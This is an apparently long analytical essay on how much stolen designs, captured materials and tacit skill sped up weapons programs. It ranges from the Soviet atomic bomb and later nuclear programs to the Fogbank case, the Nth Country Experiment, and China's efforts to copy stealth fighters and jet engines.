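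Germany had plenty of uranium, some of it from the Belgian Congo. In May 1945, one of Beria's deputies arrived in Berlin to search for it with a group of Soviet physicists dressed as secret police colonels. Close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually joined the search, when Kurchatov's entire laboratory had fewer than 100 staff.

Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, found records showing that a German company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. They had one of its managers arrested, and after a night of interrogation he said the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about twenty towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without success. In the tenth, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels in a tannery warehouse. Another group found nearly 100 tons at a bombed factory north of Berlin.

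Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the searchers had brought back 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. Oleynikov concludes that this was enough to start both reactors, the first in December 1946 and the second in June 1948. According to Khariton, who had helped find about a third of the uranium, Kurchatov believed the uranium had saved the program a year. Kurchatov was in a good position to judge, although his estimate comes to us secondhand.

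The captured uranium and the stolen design each made the other more useful. Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium, but Gordin points out that producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The plutonium design therefore helped the Soviet Union get around its shortage of rich ore. But without the German uranium to start the reactors, the physicists would have had to wait perhaps another year for the bomb's plutonium.

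### German specialists and equipment

Some Americans in the 1950s gave captured Germans most of the credit for the Soviet bomb, while Russians insisted they had contributed very little. Oleynikov, who worked at a Russian nuclear weapons center, takes a position between the two. He argues that the Soviet Union already had an American design, so the Germans did not design the bomb. Beria did ask one of them, Manfred von Ardenne, to build a bomb. Von Ardenne realized that he would never see Germany again if he agreed, and offered to work on enriching uranium instead.

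The Germans who contributed most to the 1949 test were in Riehl's group at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Only 14 German specialists worked there, but they knew how to turn uranium compounds into pure metal for reactors, which nobody in the Soviet Union had yet done on a large scale. After the test, Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labor, an honor that only one other person at the plant received. By 1950 the plant had almost 10,000 workers and no longer needed his group.

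Most of the other Germans worked on projects that came too late for the first bomb or had nothing to do with it. By the late 1940s, nearly 300 were at von Ardenne's institute, which worked mainly on enrichment. The 1949 bomb used plutonium, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb with parts made of enriched uranium until 1951. Their work was valuable later, but it cannot explain the timing of the first test.

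The enrichment program also shows how much work remained after spies had delivered plans. Soviet scientists had begun experiments with centrifuges, but after Kurchatov read the intelligence, the program switched to the method used at Oak Ridge. Its scientists had blueprints of the American plant and knew that the method worked. The first Soviet plant still produced no enriched uranium when it started up in 1948. Bearings failed, equipment corroded, and engineers had to replace nearly 5,000 leaking compressors. Even after these repairs, the plant's uranium had to be enriched further by another method before it could be used in a bomb.

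Soviet engineers later returned to centrifuges and opened a prototype plant in 1957, so the stolen plans may have delayed a better technology. But the earlier decision to set centrifuges aside is hard to call a mistake, since the early Soviet centrifuge weighed almost a ton and nobody knew whether it would ever be useful.

German equipment helped everyone in the program. Before 1945, Soviet experimenters had to borrow simple electrical meters from one another for a day or two, and some sat on packing crates because they had no chairs. For nearly five years after the war, almost every electronic component they used came from Germany. The control board at the test site contained two hundred relays from a factory that had made V-2 missiles.

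Oleynikov estimates that these German resources together saved "up to five years", which looks too high. He considers uranium possibly the most important German contribution, and Kurchatov thought the uranium had saved one year. To reach a total of five years, the instruments and specialists would have had to save another four, although Oleynikov notes that the Soviet Union bought some instruments from the United States even after May 1945. His estimate also seems to rely on an American forecast that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb, and American forecasters had badly underestimated its uranium supply.

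### Why Soviet physicists could use the papers

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a leading history of the program, David Holloway argues that Soviet scientists could make good use of the intelligence because they were already so advanced. The Soviet Union had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry (the chemistry of radioactive materials) and competent engineers. It had what Cohen and Levinthal, writing about businesses, called "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognize and use outside knowledge.

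Shamberg's account of prewar Soviet physics supports Holloway. Leningrad had the first cyclotron in Europe, and its Radium Institute had been extracting radium from Soviet ore since 1922. In 1939 and 1940, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published calculations of the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction, the process that releases energy in both reactors and bombs. By the time Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet physicists were studying several possible kinds of chain reaction.

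Their training also helped them notice what was missing from foreign journals. The physicist Georgy Flerov saw that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing articles on the splitting of uranium, concluded that those countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. Their expertise also helped them judge which foreign papers they could ignore. When Soviet searchers brought back German calculations for a reactor, the physicists found them of little use because they could already solve much harder versions of the problem.

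Some of this evidence comes from people with reputations to defend. Shamberg draws on memoirs and articles by Khariton and other scientists, and he objects to books that portray KGB spies as the fathers of the Soviet bomb. Former intelligence officers, by contrast, have had an incentive to exaggerate the role of spying. Sudoplatov, the head of Bureau No. 2, later accused Oppenheimer, Fermi, Szilard and Bohr of helping Soviet intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists investigated the charge and found it "wholly unsubstantiated". The prewar research is easier to verify, because much of it was published in scientific journals before anyone had a reason to exaggerate it.

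Soviet physicists were skilled enough to check the American design, so they could eventually have produced one of their own. This also limits how much time spying can have saved.

### Estimating the time saved

Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. It actually did so in 1949, so the intelligence saved two to three years by his estimate. Because he names only years, the saving could range from 16 months, for a bomb ready in January 1951, to 40 months, for one ready in December 1952. His estimate is an informed judgment rather than a calculation. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists says the saving was about two years "according to some estimates", but it does not say whose, so it adds little support.

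Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time. If physicists had to repeat a measurement before trusting it, they did much the same work as they would have without the stolen figure. But he accepts that spying "surely saved much uncertainty", since it reduced the risk that an unexpected problem would delay the program by years.

But checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Gordin's argument is strongest for measurements, where checking a number can take as long as finding it, and weaker for choices between methods. Dennis recounts that Los Alamos first planned a type of plutonium bomb that did not work, and then had to put its full resources into developing another. Soviet designers knew from the start which type had worked, so they still had to test that design but did not have to spend time on the one that had failed.

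Dennis also points out that the Soviet effort took about four years even with the plans in hand, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. The dates of the main steps are very similar:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders commit to the program | October 1941 | August 1945 |
| First working reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| From commitment to reactor | 14 months | 16 months |
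| From reactor to test | 31 months | 32 months |
| Total | 45 months | 48 months |

The American total depends on the starting date. Roosevelt gave only initial approval in October 1941, and if the count begins when Groves took charge in September 1942, the Americans needed less than three years. By either count, the Soviet Union did not build a bomb faster than the United States had, even with the stolen plans. The plans may still have saved time. The Soviet Union was poorer, had just lost millions of people in the war, and had much worse ore, so without help it would probably have taken considerably longer than the United States.

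The dates also raise doubt about how much time the stolen bomb design saved. Los Alamos opened in March 1943 and tested a plutonium bomb 28 months later. A Soviet team that began with no design in August 1945 could have taken 70 percent longer than Los Alamos and still have finished by August 1949, when the reactor had produced enough plutonium for a test. In that case, information about reactors and chemical plants would have saved more time than the design. If the Soviet team had instead needed twice as long as Los Alamos, starting without a design would have delayed the test by eight months.

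Western forecasts from the time are a poor guide to how long the Soviet Union would have taken without spies, even though the forecasters gave espionage little weight. Steury shows that the forecasts depended heavily on mistaken beliefs about uranium. In July 1948, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and it repeated that forecast five days before the test. British intelligence expected one by January 1951. An informant at a German chemical works reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of a purified metal used in uranium production, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. CIA analysts did not revise their forecast, because the shipments implied far more uranium than prewar geological surveys had found. The gap between their forecast and the test therefore mostly reflects uranium they did not know about.

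The easiest figure to defend is a saving of about two years, at the lower end of Holloway's range. It allows for the work of checking the stolen information, which Gordin is right to stress, and for the long wait for plutonium. The extra year that Kurchatov credited to the captured uranium can't simply be added, because design work and plutonium production went on at the same time.

Spying could have saved more time than it did. In September 1941, the Soviet agent Donald Maclean reported from London that British experts thought a bomb was possible within two years. The Soviet government did not set up its atomic project until February 1943, and in April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. The full effort began only after Hiroshima. Holloway believes that the intelligence would have played a larger role if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during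 the war. But they had few scientists or factories to spare while fighting Germany, so believing Maclean in 1941 might not have brought the first test much closer.

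## Why documents alone did not build bombs elsewhere

The Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb even with stolen plans, but it was short of so many things that it is hard to tell which shortage mattered most. Other programs had plenty of some of the four inputs (information, equipment and materials, skill, and organization) but lacked others. Comparing them gives a better idea of how much a design helps without the other three inputs.

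### Britain

Britain should have found the American bomb easier to copy than the Soviet Union did, because British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought home experience as well as information. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research center. Dennis points out that the Soviet Union also started from what Fuchs knew, but had only his documents.

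The United States stopped helping Britain soon after the war. Under the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, an American who passed on restricted atomic information could face the death penalty. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, dates the secret British decision to build a bomb to January 1947 and the first British test to October 1952, 69 months later. The Soviet Union took 48 months.

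Britain had enough uranium, because it was receiving half of what the Belgian Congo shipped, but it had no plants to turn the uranium into bomb material. In 1942, it had lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant, and after the war it was nearly bankrupt and still paying for troops around the world. The ministers who approved the bomb in January 1947 met without the main economic ministers.

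The British bomb also differed from the American one. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi mention this as a sign that Britain had to work out much of the technology again. But Dennis gives a simpler reason for at least part of the difference. American crews had finished assembling their wartime bombs in flight, and the British changed the design because they feared that their own weapon might arm itself. This deliberate change does not necessarily mean that they had failed to copy the American design.

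MacKenzie's list of nuclear programs gives approximate dates for each:

| Program | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |

Only the Soviet Union and Britain are known to have begun by copying the American design, yet France took no longer than Britain. The comparison is rough, because governments moved at different speeds for political reasons and France could read much that had still been secret in 1947. But France's speed makes sense if producing bomb material, which each country had to do for itself, usually took longer than designing the bomb.

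### Livermore's first tests

The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. It had money, bomb material and a government that wanted it to succeed. Staff with the right clearances could read everything Los Alamos had written down. But few of the staff had ever designed a nuclear weapon. Most of the original group came from a Berkeley team of about forty, roughly half of whom were physicists just out of graduate school.

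Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both failed. The first left the tower that held the device standing. A hydrogen bomb test in April 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory's first success came in March 1955, 30 months after it opened, whereas Los Alamos had produced the first atomic explosion in history within 28 months of opening.

Dennis uses these failures to show how little documents can do for people without experience. But Livermore's designers wanted very different weapons from those built at Los Alamos and used unfamiliar materials, so the Los Alamos papers did not describe what they were building. Poor relations between the laboratories also made it harder to get advice in person. If Livermore had started by copying a tested bomb, the copy might well have worked.

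MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that every foreign program known when they wrote in 1995 seemed to have succeeded in its first test, although most had little contact with experienced designers. That fact supports this reading and counts against their own argument. North Korea was a later exception, as its first test in 2006 produced a much smaller explosion than planned. The earlier programs had good reason to be cautious with a first bomb, since they had little material to waste and a failure would have been a public humiliation, whereas Livermore could take more risks. Livermore's failures are therefore better evidence that beginners struggle to judge how far they can depart from a proven design than that they cannot build a simple bomb.

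### Pakistan, Libya and Iraq

If press reports are correct, Pakistan received more than documents. Dennis writes that China reportedly gave it blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistan had also learned about enrichment from A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for the European enrichment company URENCO.

Dennis thinks China's gift of a bomb design and a first batch of material had little effect on how quickly Pakistan developed its own bomb, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn to build one. If so, the case is unusually good evidence that skill matters, since Pakistan had been given the two things a new program most obviously lacks.

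But the evidence is thin. The newspaper account Dennis cites rests on statements by Khan, who had a reputation to protect. It is also unclear when Pakistan first had a usable weapon. MacKenzie's list has only a question mark for the date, so nobody can calculate the time saved. The gift might also have been valuable without making the program any faster. Two bombs' worth of uranium would have been useful insurance in a crisis, and a design that had already worked would have reduced the risk of a later failure.

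Libya tried to solve this problem by buying equipment. Khan apparently promised it a turnkey system with everything needed to produce nuclear weapons, including the means to machine the bomb material. Dennis questions whether anyone in Libya could have operated it. Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler, had already bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could use. Without its own experts, Libya would have depended on Khan for every skill it lacked, and would have struggled to tell whether he was selling it faulty equipment.

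Libya apparently never received a complete system, so Dennis's doubts went untested. They are still reasonable, because a laboratory that buys a PCR machine has to learn to operate one device, whereas Libya would have had to run a whole industry.

Iraq got further because it had more engineers and was better at buying equipment, but MacKenzie and Spinardi write that it still needed time to learn to use what it had bought. When it lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had not yet solved all the problems of producing bomb material or designing a weapon. For part of its enrichment work, it used a method from the Manhattan Project that had been slow even for the United States. According to Dennis, Western intelligence agencies missed this partly because they assumed Iraq would start where other countries had left off. They overestimated its skills and so looked for the wrong equipment.

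### How programs found skilled people

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American officials worried that its unemployed weapons scientists would go to work for countries that wanted a bomb. The United States paid many of them to do peaceful research instead. Carrigan found that the feared exodus never happened, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all had weapons programs at the time and might have been expected to recruit them.

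In her account, successful programs almost always relied on their own citizens. These programs educated scientists at home, sent some to foreign laboratories for a few years, often as part of a civilian energy program, and then brought them back to train others. South Africa is her main example. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Most of this training was in peaceful nuclear technology, but it gave South Africa people who could later build a weapons program.

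The exceptions include the Soviet Union, which used captured German specialists to purify uranium, and Iran, which appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers one difficult skill. Both countries already had scientists who could learn from the newcomers. This absorptive capacity, which also helped Soviet physicists use the stolen papers, takes far longer to acquire than a set of blueprints. Libya had less of it, so a single foreign expert would have been much less useful there.

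### Fogbank

In the 2000s, the United States had to relearn how to make a classified material code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee had produced Fogbank in the 1980s, but production stopped in the 1990s and workers dismantled the facilities, except for a small pilot plant.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had "lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material." The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. NNSA knew in 2000 that this was one of the biggest risks to the W76 program. It planned to build a new plant early, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look for a substitute material.

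The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. NNSA stopped funding the pilot plant in 2003, then restored some of the money in 2004. It dropped the idea of a substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, even though its own review of an earlier warhead program had warned against that assumption. In March 2007, engineers discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

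GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems;
- $23 million to develop a substitute after all;
- $24 million to keep the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, and its technicians, ready while they waited.

NNSA disputed part of this account. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied losing the recipe or forgetting how to make the material. It blamed the earlier decision to close the plant, and conceded only that the retirement of experienced staff had "complicated" restarting production. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*) that the agency had kept its crucial skills, though he admitted that retaining and training scientists was a continuing concern. The Center thought the GAO report showed terrible management rather than a lack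 of expertise.

The dates indicate that the extra year came mainly from opening the plant late. NNSA had allowed two years to test and perfect the process in the new plant. The plant opened in about March 2006, and the agency says it was producing good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, so relearning the process took roughly as long as expected. GAO also noticed that the two delays were almost exactly the same length. But NNSA had still lost some knowledge of the process, since it set aside two years to relearn it.

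NNSA had historical records of how Fogbank was made. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a 2009 article from a Los Alamos journal, which says that staff used these records to reconstruct the process because most of the original workers were no longer available. They learned other things only by making the material, including that certain techniques had a large effect on its quality. Years earlier, a weapons specialist quoted in MacKenzie's book had said that documents were never exact enough for somebody else to repeat the work, and that people in the production plants learned how to fill the gaps.

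Better records help, but a country without people who already work with plutonium would get less from them. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, now closed, made thousands of plutonium cores for American weapons and documented every process in detail. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), those documents still help its staff make better decisions. These staff already work with plutonium and can judge what an old record means.

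### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, contrary to the common view that the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. Textbooks and published reports will survive, but designers' tacit knowledge might not. If everyone stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last people with that experience would die without passing it on. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

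Much of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers relied on computer programs to simulate explosions, but they considered a prediction within 25 percent of the measured result pretty good. They therefore needed a feel for which simulations to trust and which small changes to a weapon might matter. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic."

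Even a physicist with a suitable background needed about five years to become a useful weapons designer and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s, one interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States, down from a peak of eighty in about 1976. Another counted about seventy, probably because the two had different ideas of who was good enough to include.

The physicists who founded Los Alamos had also underestimated how much practical work a bomb would take. In 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

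Some of the designers had a reason to emphasize their own judgment. They were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and their case looked stronger the more their work depended on experience that only testing could provide. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this. They also admit that American designers were working on compact, highly refined weapons that left little room for error, while simpler and heavier bombs are more forgiving. The ten-year training time is therefore for the hardest version of the job.

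Los Alamos shows that a country doesn't need ten years to produce its first designers. Nobody there had designed a nuclear weapon before 1943, and the laboratory exploded one in 1945. People starting again in a disarmed world would already know that a bomb was possible and roughly how hard it was to make. They could also draw on skills from nuclear power stations and conventional weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi list these advantages among the limits of their argument, and add that there might be a simpler route to a crude weapon. In their newspaper article, they write that people willing to take shortcuts might put one together "reasonably quickly," as South Africa to some extent did.

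With these limits, uninvention looks more like a delay than a loss, and the length of the delay would depend on what else had disappeared. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats lost skill as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex. In his account, a country that wanted its disarmament to last would also have to break up the institutions, materials and ways of thinking that support the weapons. This version of the idea is more convincing, and Fogbank fits it well. The United States lost a plant and most of the people who had run it, but still had the laboratories, the money and a customer in the Navy, and recovered the process in a few years.

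### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, when four countries had nuclear weapons and China was about to become the fifth, the American government tested whether a small country could design a bomb without secret information. Officials named the project the Nth Country Experiment because they wanted to know which country, the "nth country," would be the last to get nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the Livermore laboratory hired three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from published sources.

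The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment began in the university library. Much of the most useful material came from Atoms for Peace, an American program to spread civilian nuclear technology. When they wanted to test an idea, they wrote a detailed description of the experiment and handed it to an intermediary. Experienced bomb designers, whose names they never learned, calculated what would have happened and sent back the result.

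The physicists submitted their design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. Officials sent them to lecture about it at government agencies before anyone told them whether it was any good. After the last lecture, a Livermore designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang," about the same size as the one at Hiroshima.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that only experienced people can design a nuclear weapon. The three had no documents from Los Alamos, no teacher and no background in the subject, and they spent less time on the design than a weapons laboratory takes to train a junior designer. A government could have assigned a hundred people to the same task. *Nautilus* concludes that the real obstacle for a new nuclear power is getting uranium or plutonium, which fits the British and French dates.

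The physicists had some help that a small country would lack. When they proposed an experiment, people with years of experience in weapons design replied, and the physicists learned from each reply whether they were on the right track. A real program would have had to build the equipment, run the experiment and decide whether the measurements were reliable, which would have taken longer and produced some wrong results. The three also had American doctorates and access to computers, so their success shows what trained physicists can do without weapons experience, but it is little evidence of what a country without such physicists could do.

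More importantly, nobody built their bomb, so the experiment left out producing the material, shaping the parts and assembling the weapon, where much of the skill lies. Even at Livermore, designers in the late 1980s received 150 to 200 reports a month for each type of weapon about nicks, scratches and similar flaws in finished parts, and had to decide which ones mattered. A team that had worked only on paper would have had no experience of making such decisions. It could have learned, as Iran's engineers learned to wear gloves, but only by making things and seeing some fail.

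The experiment therefore suggests that tacit knowledge matters less in the basic design of a bomb than MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews imply, but it hardly affects the case for its importance in manufacturing. It also suggests that a stolen design is less useful than it appears, since three beginners managed without one. A stolen design could have saved them up to three years of part-time work, but they would still have needed a reactor or an enrichment plant, and thousands of people to run it.

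The experiment does not contradict Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper." He thinks other governments can use the delay for diplomacy or sanctions. But if a country has money, time and a civilian nuclear industry, and wants a bomb badly enough, he expects it to be very difficult to stop, as North Korea has shown.

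## When copying modern weapons works and when it fails

Weapons have become far more complicated since the atomic spies of the 1940s, but thieves can also take far more. The atomic spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages, whereas Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that the growth in complexity has mattered more than the growth in theft, and that a stolen design now saves a rival much less than it did a century ago.

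### More parts and finer tolerances

Gilli and Gilli's argument starts with the number of parts. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. A machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 125,000 for 500 parts and about 45 billion for 300,000. In most pairs, the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

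The part counts are rough because they depend on what is considered a part. The B-29 had about 105,000 parts in the 1940s, more than Gilli and Gilli's figure for the 1950s. The trend toward greater complexity is still hard to doubt, especially for software. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million.

Small manufacturing errors also matter more than they used to. In a modern jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimeter in the gap around a rotating part can affect the whole system. A stealth aircraft can become easy to detect on radar if three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

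A copier therefore needs more knowledge before it can begin, and much of that knowledge has few civilian uses. During the First World War, car makers could start making aircraft with the factories and skills they already had. Rolls-Royce was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Developing a modern fighter requires supersonic wind tunnels, stealth coatings and test pilots with combat experience, none of which a car maker has.

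The Soviet navy ran into this problem with submarine propellers. The spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The missing input was equipment, which the Soviet Union was able to buy in the early 1980s. Toshiba supplied suitable machines and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controls, in breach of Western export rules.

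Skill is harder to buy, because it is now spread across so many people. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Klaus Fuchs could describe the main features of the plutonium bomb by himself, but a defector from the F-35 program would know only a small part of the aircraft.

Stolen files do not fill all these gaps. Mauro Gilli told Gady, a journalist at The Diplomat, that the files might be out of date, leave out how to produce certain materials, or contain instructions that make no sense to outsiders. He still thought having them was much better than not having them.

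### Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing two rising powers. The British battleship HMS Dreadnought entered service in 1906 with the firepower of two or three older battleships, which made existing fleets obsolete. Germany then had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships.

German leaders made the task harder. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, feared he would lose the political support he needed for his fleet if ships became more expensive. The navy ignored intelligence about the Dreadnought, and its shipyards kept producing obsolete designs until late 1905, although they had known about the new type since 1903.

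Germany caught up in three to five years anyway. By 1911, German companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners. Krupp's six-inch armor was about as strong as eight-inch armor from a British rival. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, when most of its experience was with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It had much more foreign help than Germany. Besides the stolen data, it obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, received Israeli help with radar and fire control, and had Russian experts train its workers to assemble the Su-27, a Russian fighter. Its stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22.

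| | German battleships | Chinese stealth fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon to match | HMS Dreadnought, in service 1906 | F-22, in service 2005 |
| Relevant experience | Just over a decade of building warships | Mostly old Soviet fighter designs |
| Foreign help | Limited, and partly ignored | Stolen data, a crashed F-117, Russian and Israeli expertise |
| Result, according to Gilli and Gilli | Caught up in three to five years | Still behind after about twenty |

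The last row exaggerates the difference because the two periods start at different points. Germany's starts when the Dreadnought appeared, while China's starts with its own program, several years before the F-22 entered service. Counting from the F-22's entry into service, China took twelve years to field a stealth fighter, which is still much longer than Germany took, and the fighter was not as good as the F-22.

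Germany was also better prepared than its short history of shipbuilding suggests. Krupp already made excellent steel, and the German chemical industry could produce better propellants for the guns. Germany's absorptive capacity was high in the industries that supplied some of the most important parts of a battleship, although Gilli and Gilli describe the country's capacity as relatively low.

### How much theft saved China

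Gilli and Gilli conclude that China gained little time from imitation, since the F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years. But as with the Tu-4 and the B-29, the leader's schedule doesn't show how long the copier would have needed without help. The United States had already built the F-117 and had the world's most experienced aircraft industry. China started far behind, so if it took about as long, imitation may have saved it many years.

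Their cost comparison has a similar weakness. They quote estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22, and conclude that China's cost advantage was only 14 to 20 percent. Their own figures give 16 to 30 percent. Also, a stolen design should save money mainly in development, which per-aircraft cost estimates often leave out.

Their most unusual evidence comes from the United States, which stopped making the F-22 in 2011. An Air Force study in 2017 found that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 aircraft. The Air Force had every drawing and could have consulted many of the people who built the original. But anyone reopening a production line also has to pay for tools and find new suppliers, so the $10 billion is not a measure of lost skill.

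Thieves seem to have gained more from designs for individual parts. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* describes the case of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who admitted helping hackers steal data on American military aircraft. Many of the documents were neither classified nor subject to export controls. The US Air Force said in 2016 that such thefts had together saved China a great deal of time and let it copy a wide variety of components that would have cost millions of dollars to develop. The Air Force had reason to stress the damage, but its claim fits Gilli and Gilli's theory quite well, because a stolen drawing of one component can be useful even if the thief can't yet build an aircraft around it.

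### Jet engines

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and uses the hot gas to spin a turbine, which drives the compressor. In a modern fighter, the gas can be hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. Engineers keep the blades from melting by passing cooler air through tiny holes in them.

If one of these holes is slightly too narrow, less air gets through and part of the blade overheats. An impurity in the metal can then start a crack. The gap between the blades and the casing has to be just as exact. If it is too wide, gas leaks past the blades without pushing them, and if it is too narrow, the blades scrape the casing as they heat up and stretch. Mauro Gilli listed uneven cooling holes and impure castings among the tiny mistakes he described to Gady.

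An engine with such flaws may run well at first and then wear out quickly. In 2004, China broke a licensing agreement with Russia and set out to build its own version of the Su-27, the J-11. According to Gilli and Gilli, the J-11's Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27. Even when a drawing specifies the width of a cooling hole, the factory has to learn how to drill every hole to that width.

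China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the money did not solve the problem quickly. In 2015, an engine intended for the J-20 exploded during a ground test, and an anonymous source said in 2018 that engineers still had not found the main reason for its problems. The air force had meanwhile fitted the J-20 with an older Chinese engine, but three of the four J-20s at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018 flew with Russian engines.

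Gilli and Gilli's best evidence is about the engines, because outsiders could at least see which ones China was buying from Russia and which it trusted for public flight displays. Their case against the J-20's stealth depends largely on features of its shape, such as the small wings in front of the main ones, that make it easier for radar to detect from ahead. They had little information about its sensors, so they inferred from reports of trouble with simpler software that the sensors were poor.

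### The critics' objections

Robert Farley, an American professor who writes about air power, questioned the comparison with Germany. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019), he pointed out that the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, while stealth depended on cutting-edge research. The United States and Japan had thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley suggested precision-guided munitions as a better modern equivalent, because they also combine existing technologies. China seems to have mastered these munitions better than stealth.

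Gilli and Gilli called Farley's points "very valid" in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the first part of their reply. They had already told Gady that they chose their cases because China had more trade, foreign investment and stolen data than Germany ever had, so it should have found copying easy if these things helped enough. This is a good reason to study China, but it doesn't answer Farley's objection. China might have struggled because stealth was a harder kind of invention than the Dreadnought, even if weapons in general had not become harder to copy.

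Farley also noted that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of every other country. Gilli and Gilli discussed this point in the second part of their reply. China's progress looks slow against the American lead but fast compared with Russia's.

The debate continued in *International Security*, which had published the original article. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) contains responses from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Shahryar Pasandideh, together with Gilli and Gilli's reply. The original article had criticized Horowitz for writing that specific technologies were not difficult to copy, and for warning that military technology might become increasingly "lootable".

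Political scientists' most common objection was that a country could catch up if it wanted to badly enough. Mauro Gilli replied in the interview with Gady that some production skills take a very long time to learn, however much a government wants them. He claimed that imitation had become much harder, not that it was impossible, so his answer leaves open whether China would eventually succeed.

### How China learned to use foreign technology

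China has built a large system for turning foreign technology into weapons of its own. Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research*, describes the official strategy in four steps:

1. Introduce: get the technology by buying it, stealing it, reading about it or hiring people who know it.
2. Digest: analyze it and work out how it functions.
3. Absorb: combine it with what Chinese engineers already know.
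4. Re-innovate: produce a new version suited to Chinese needs.

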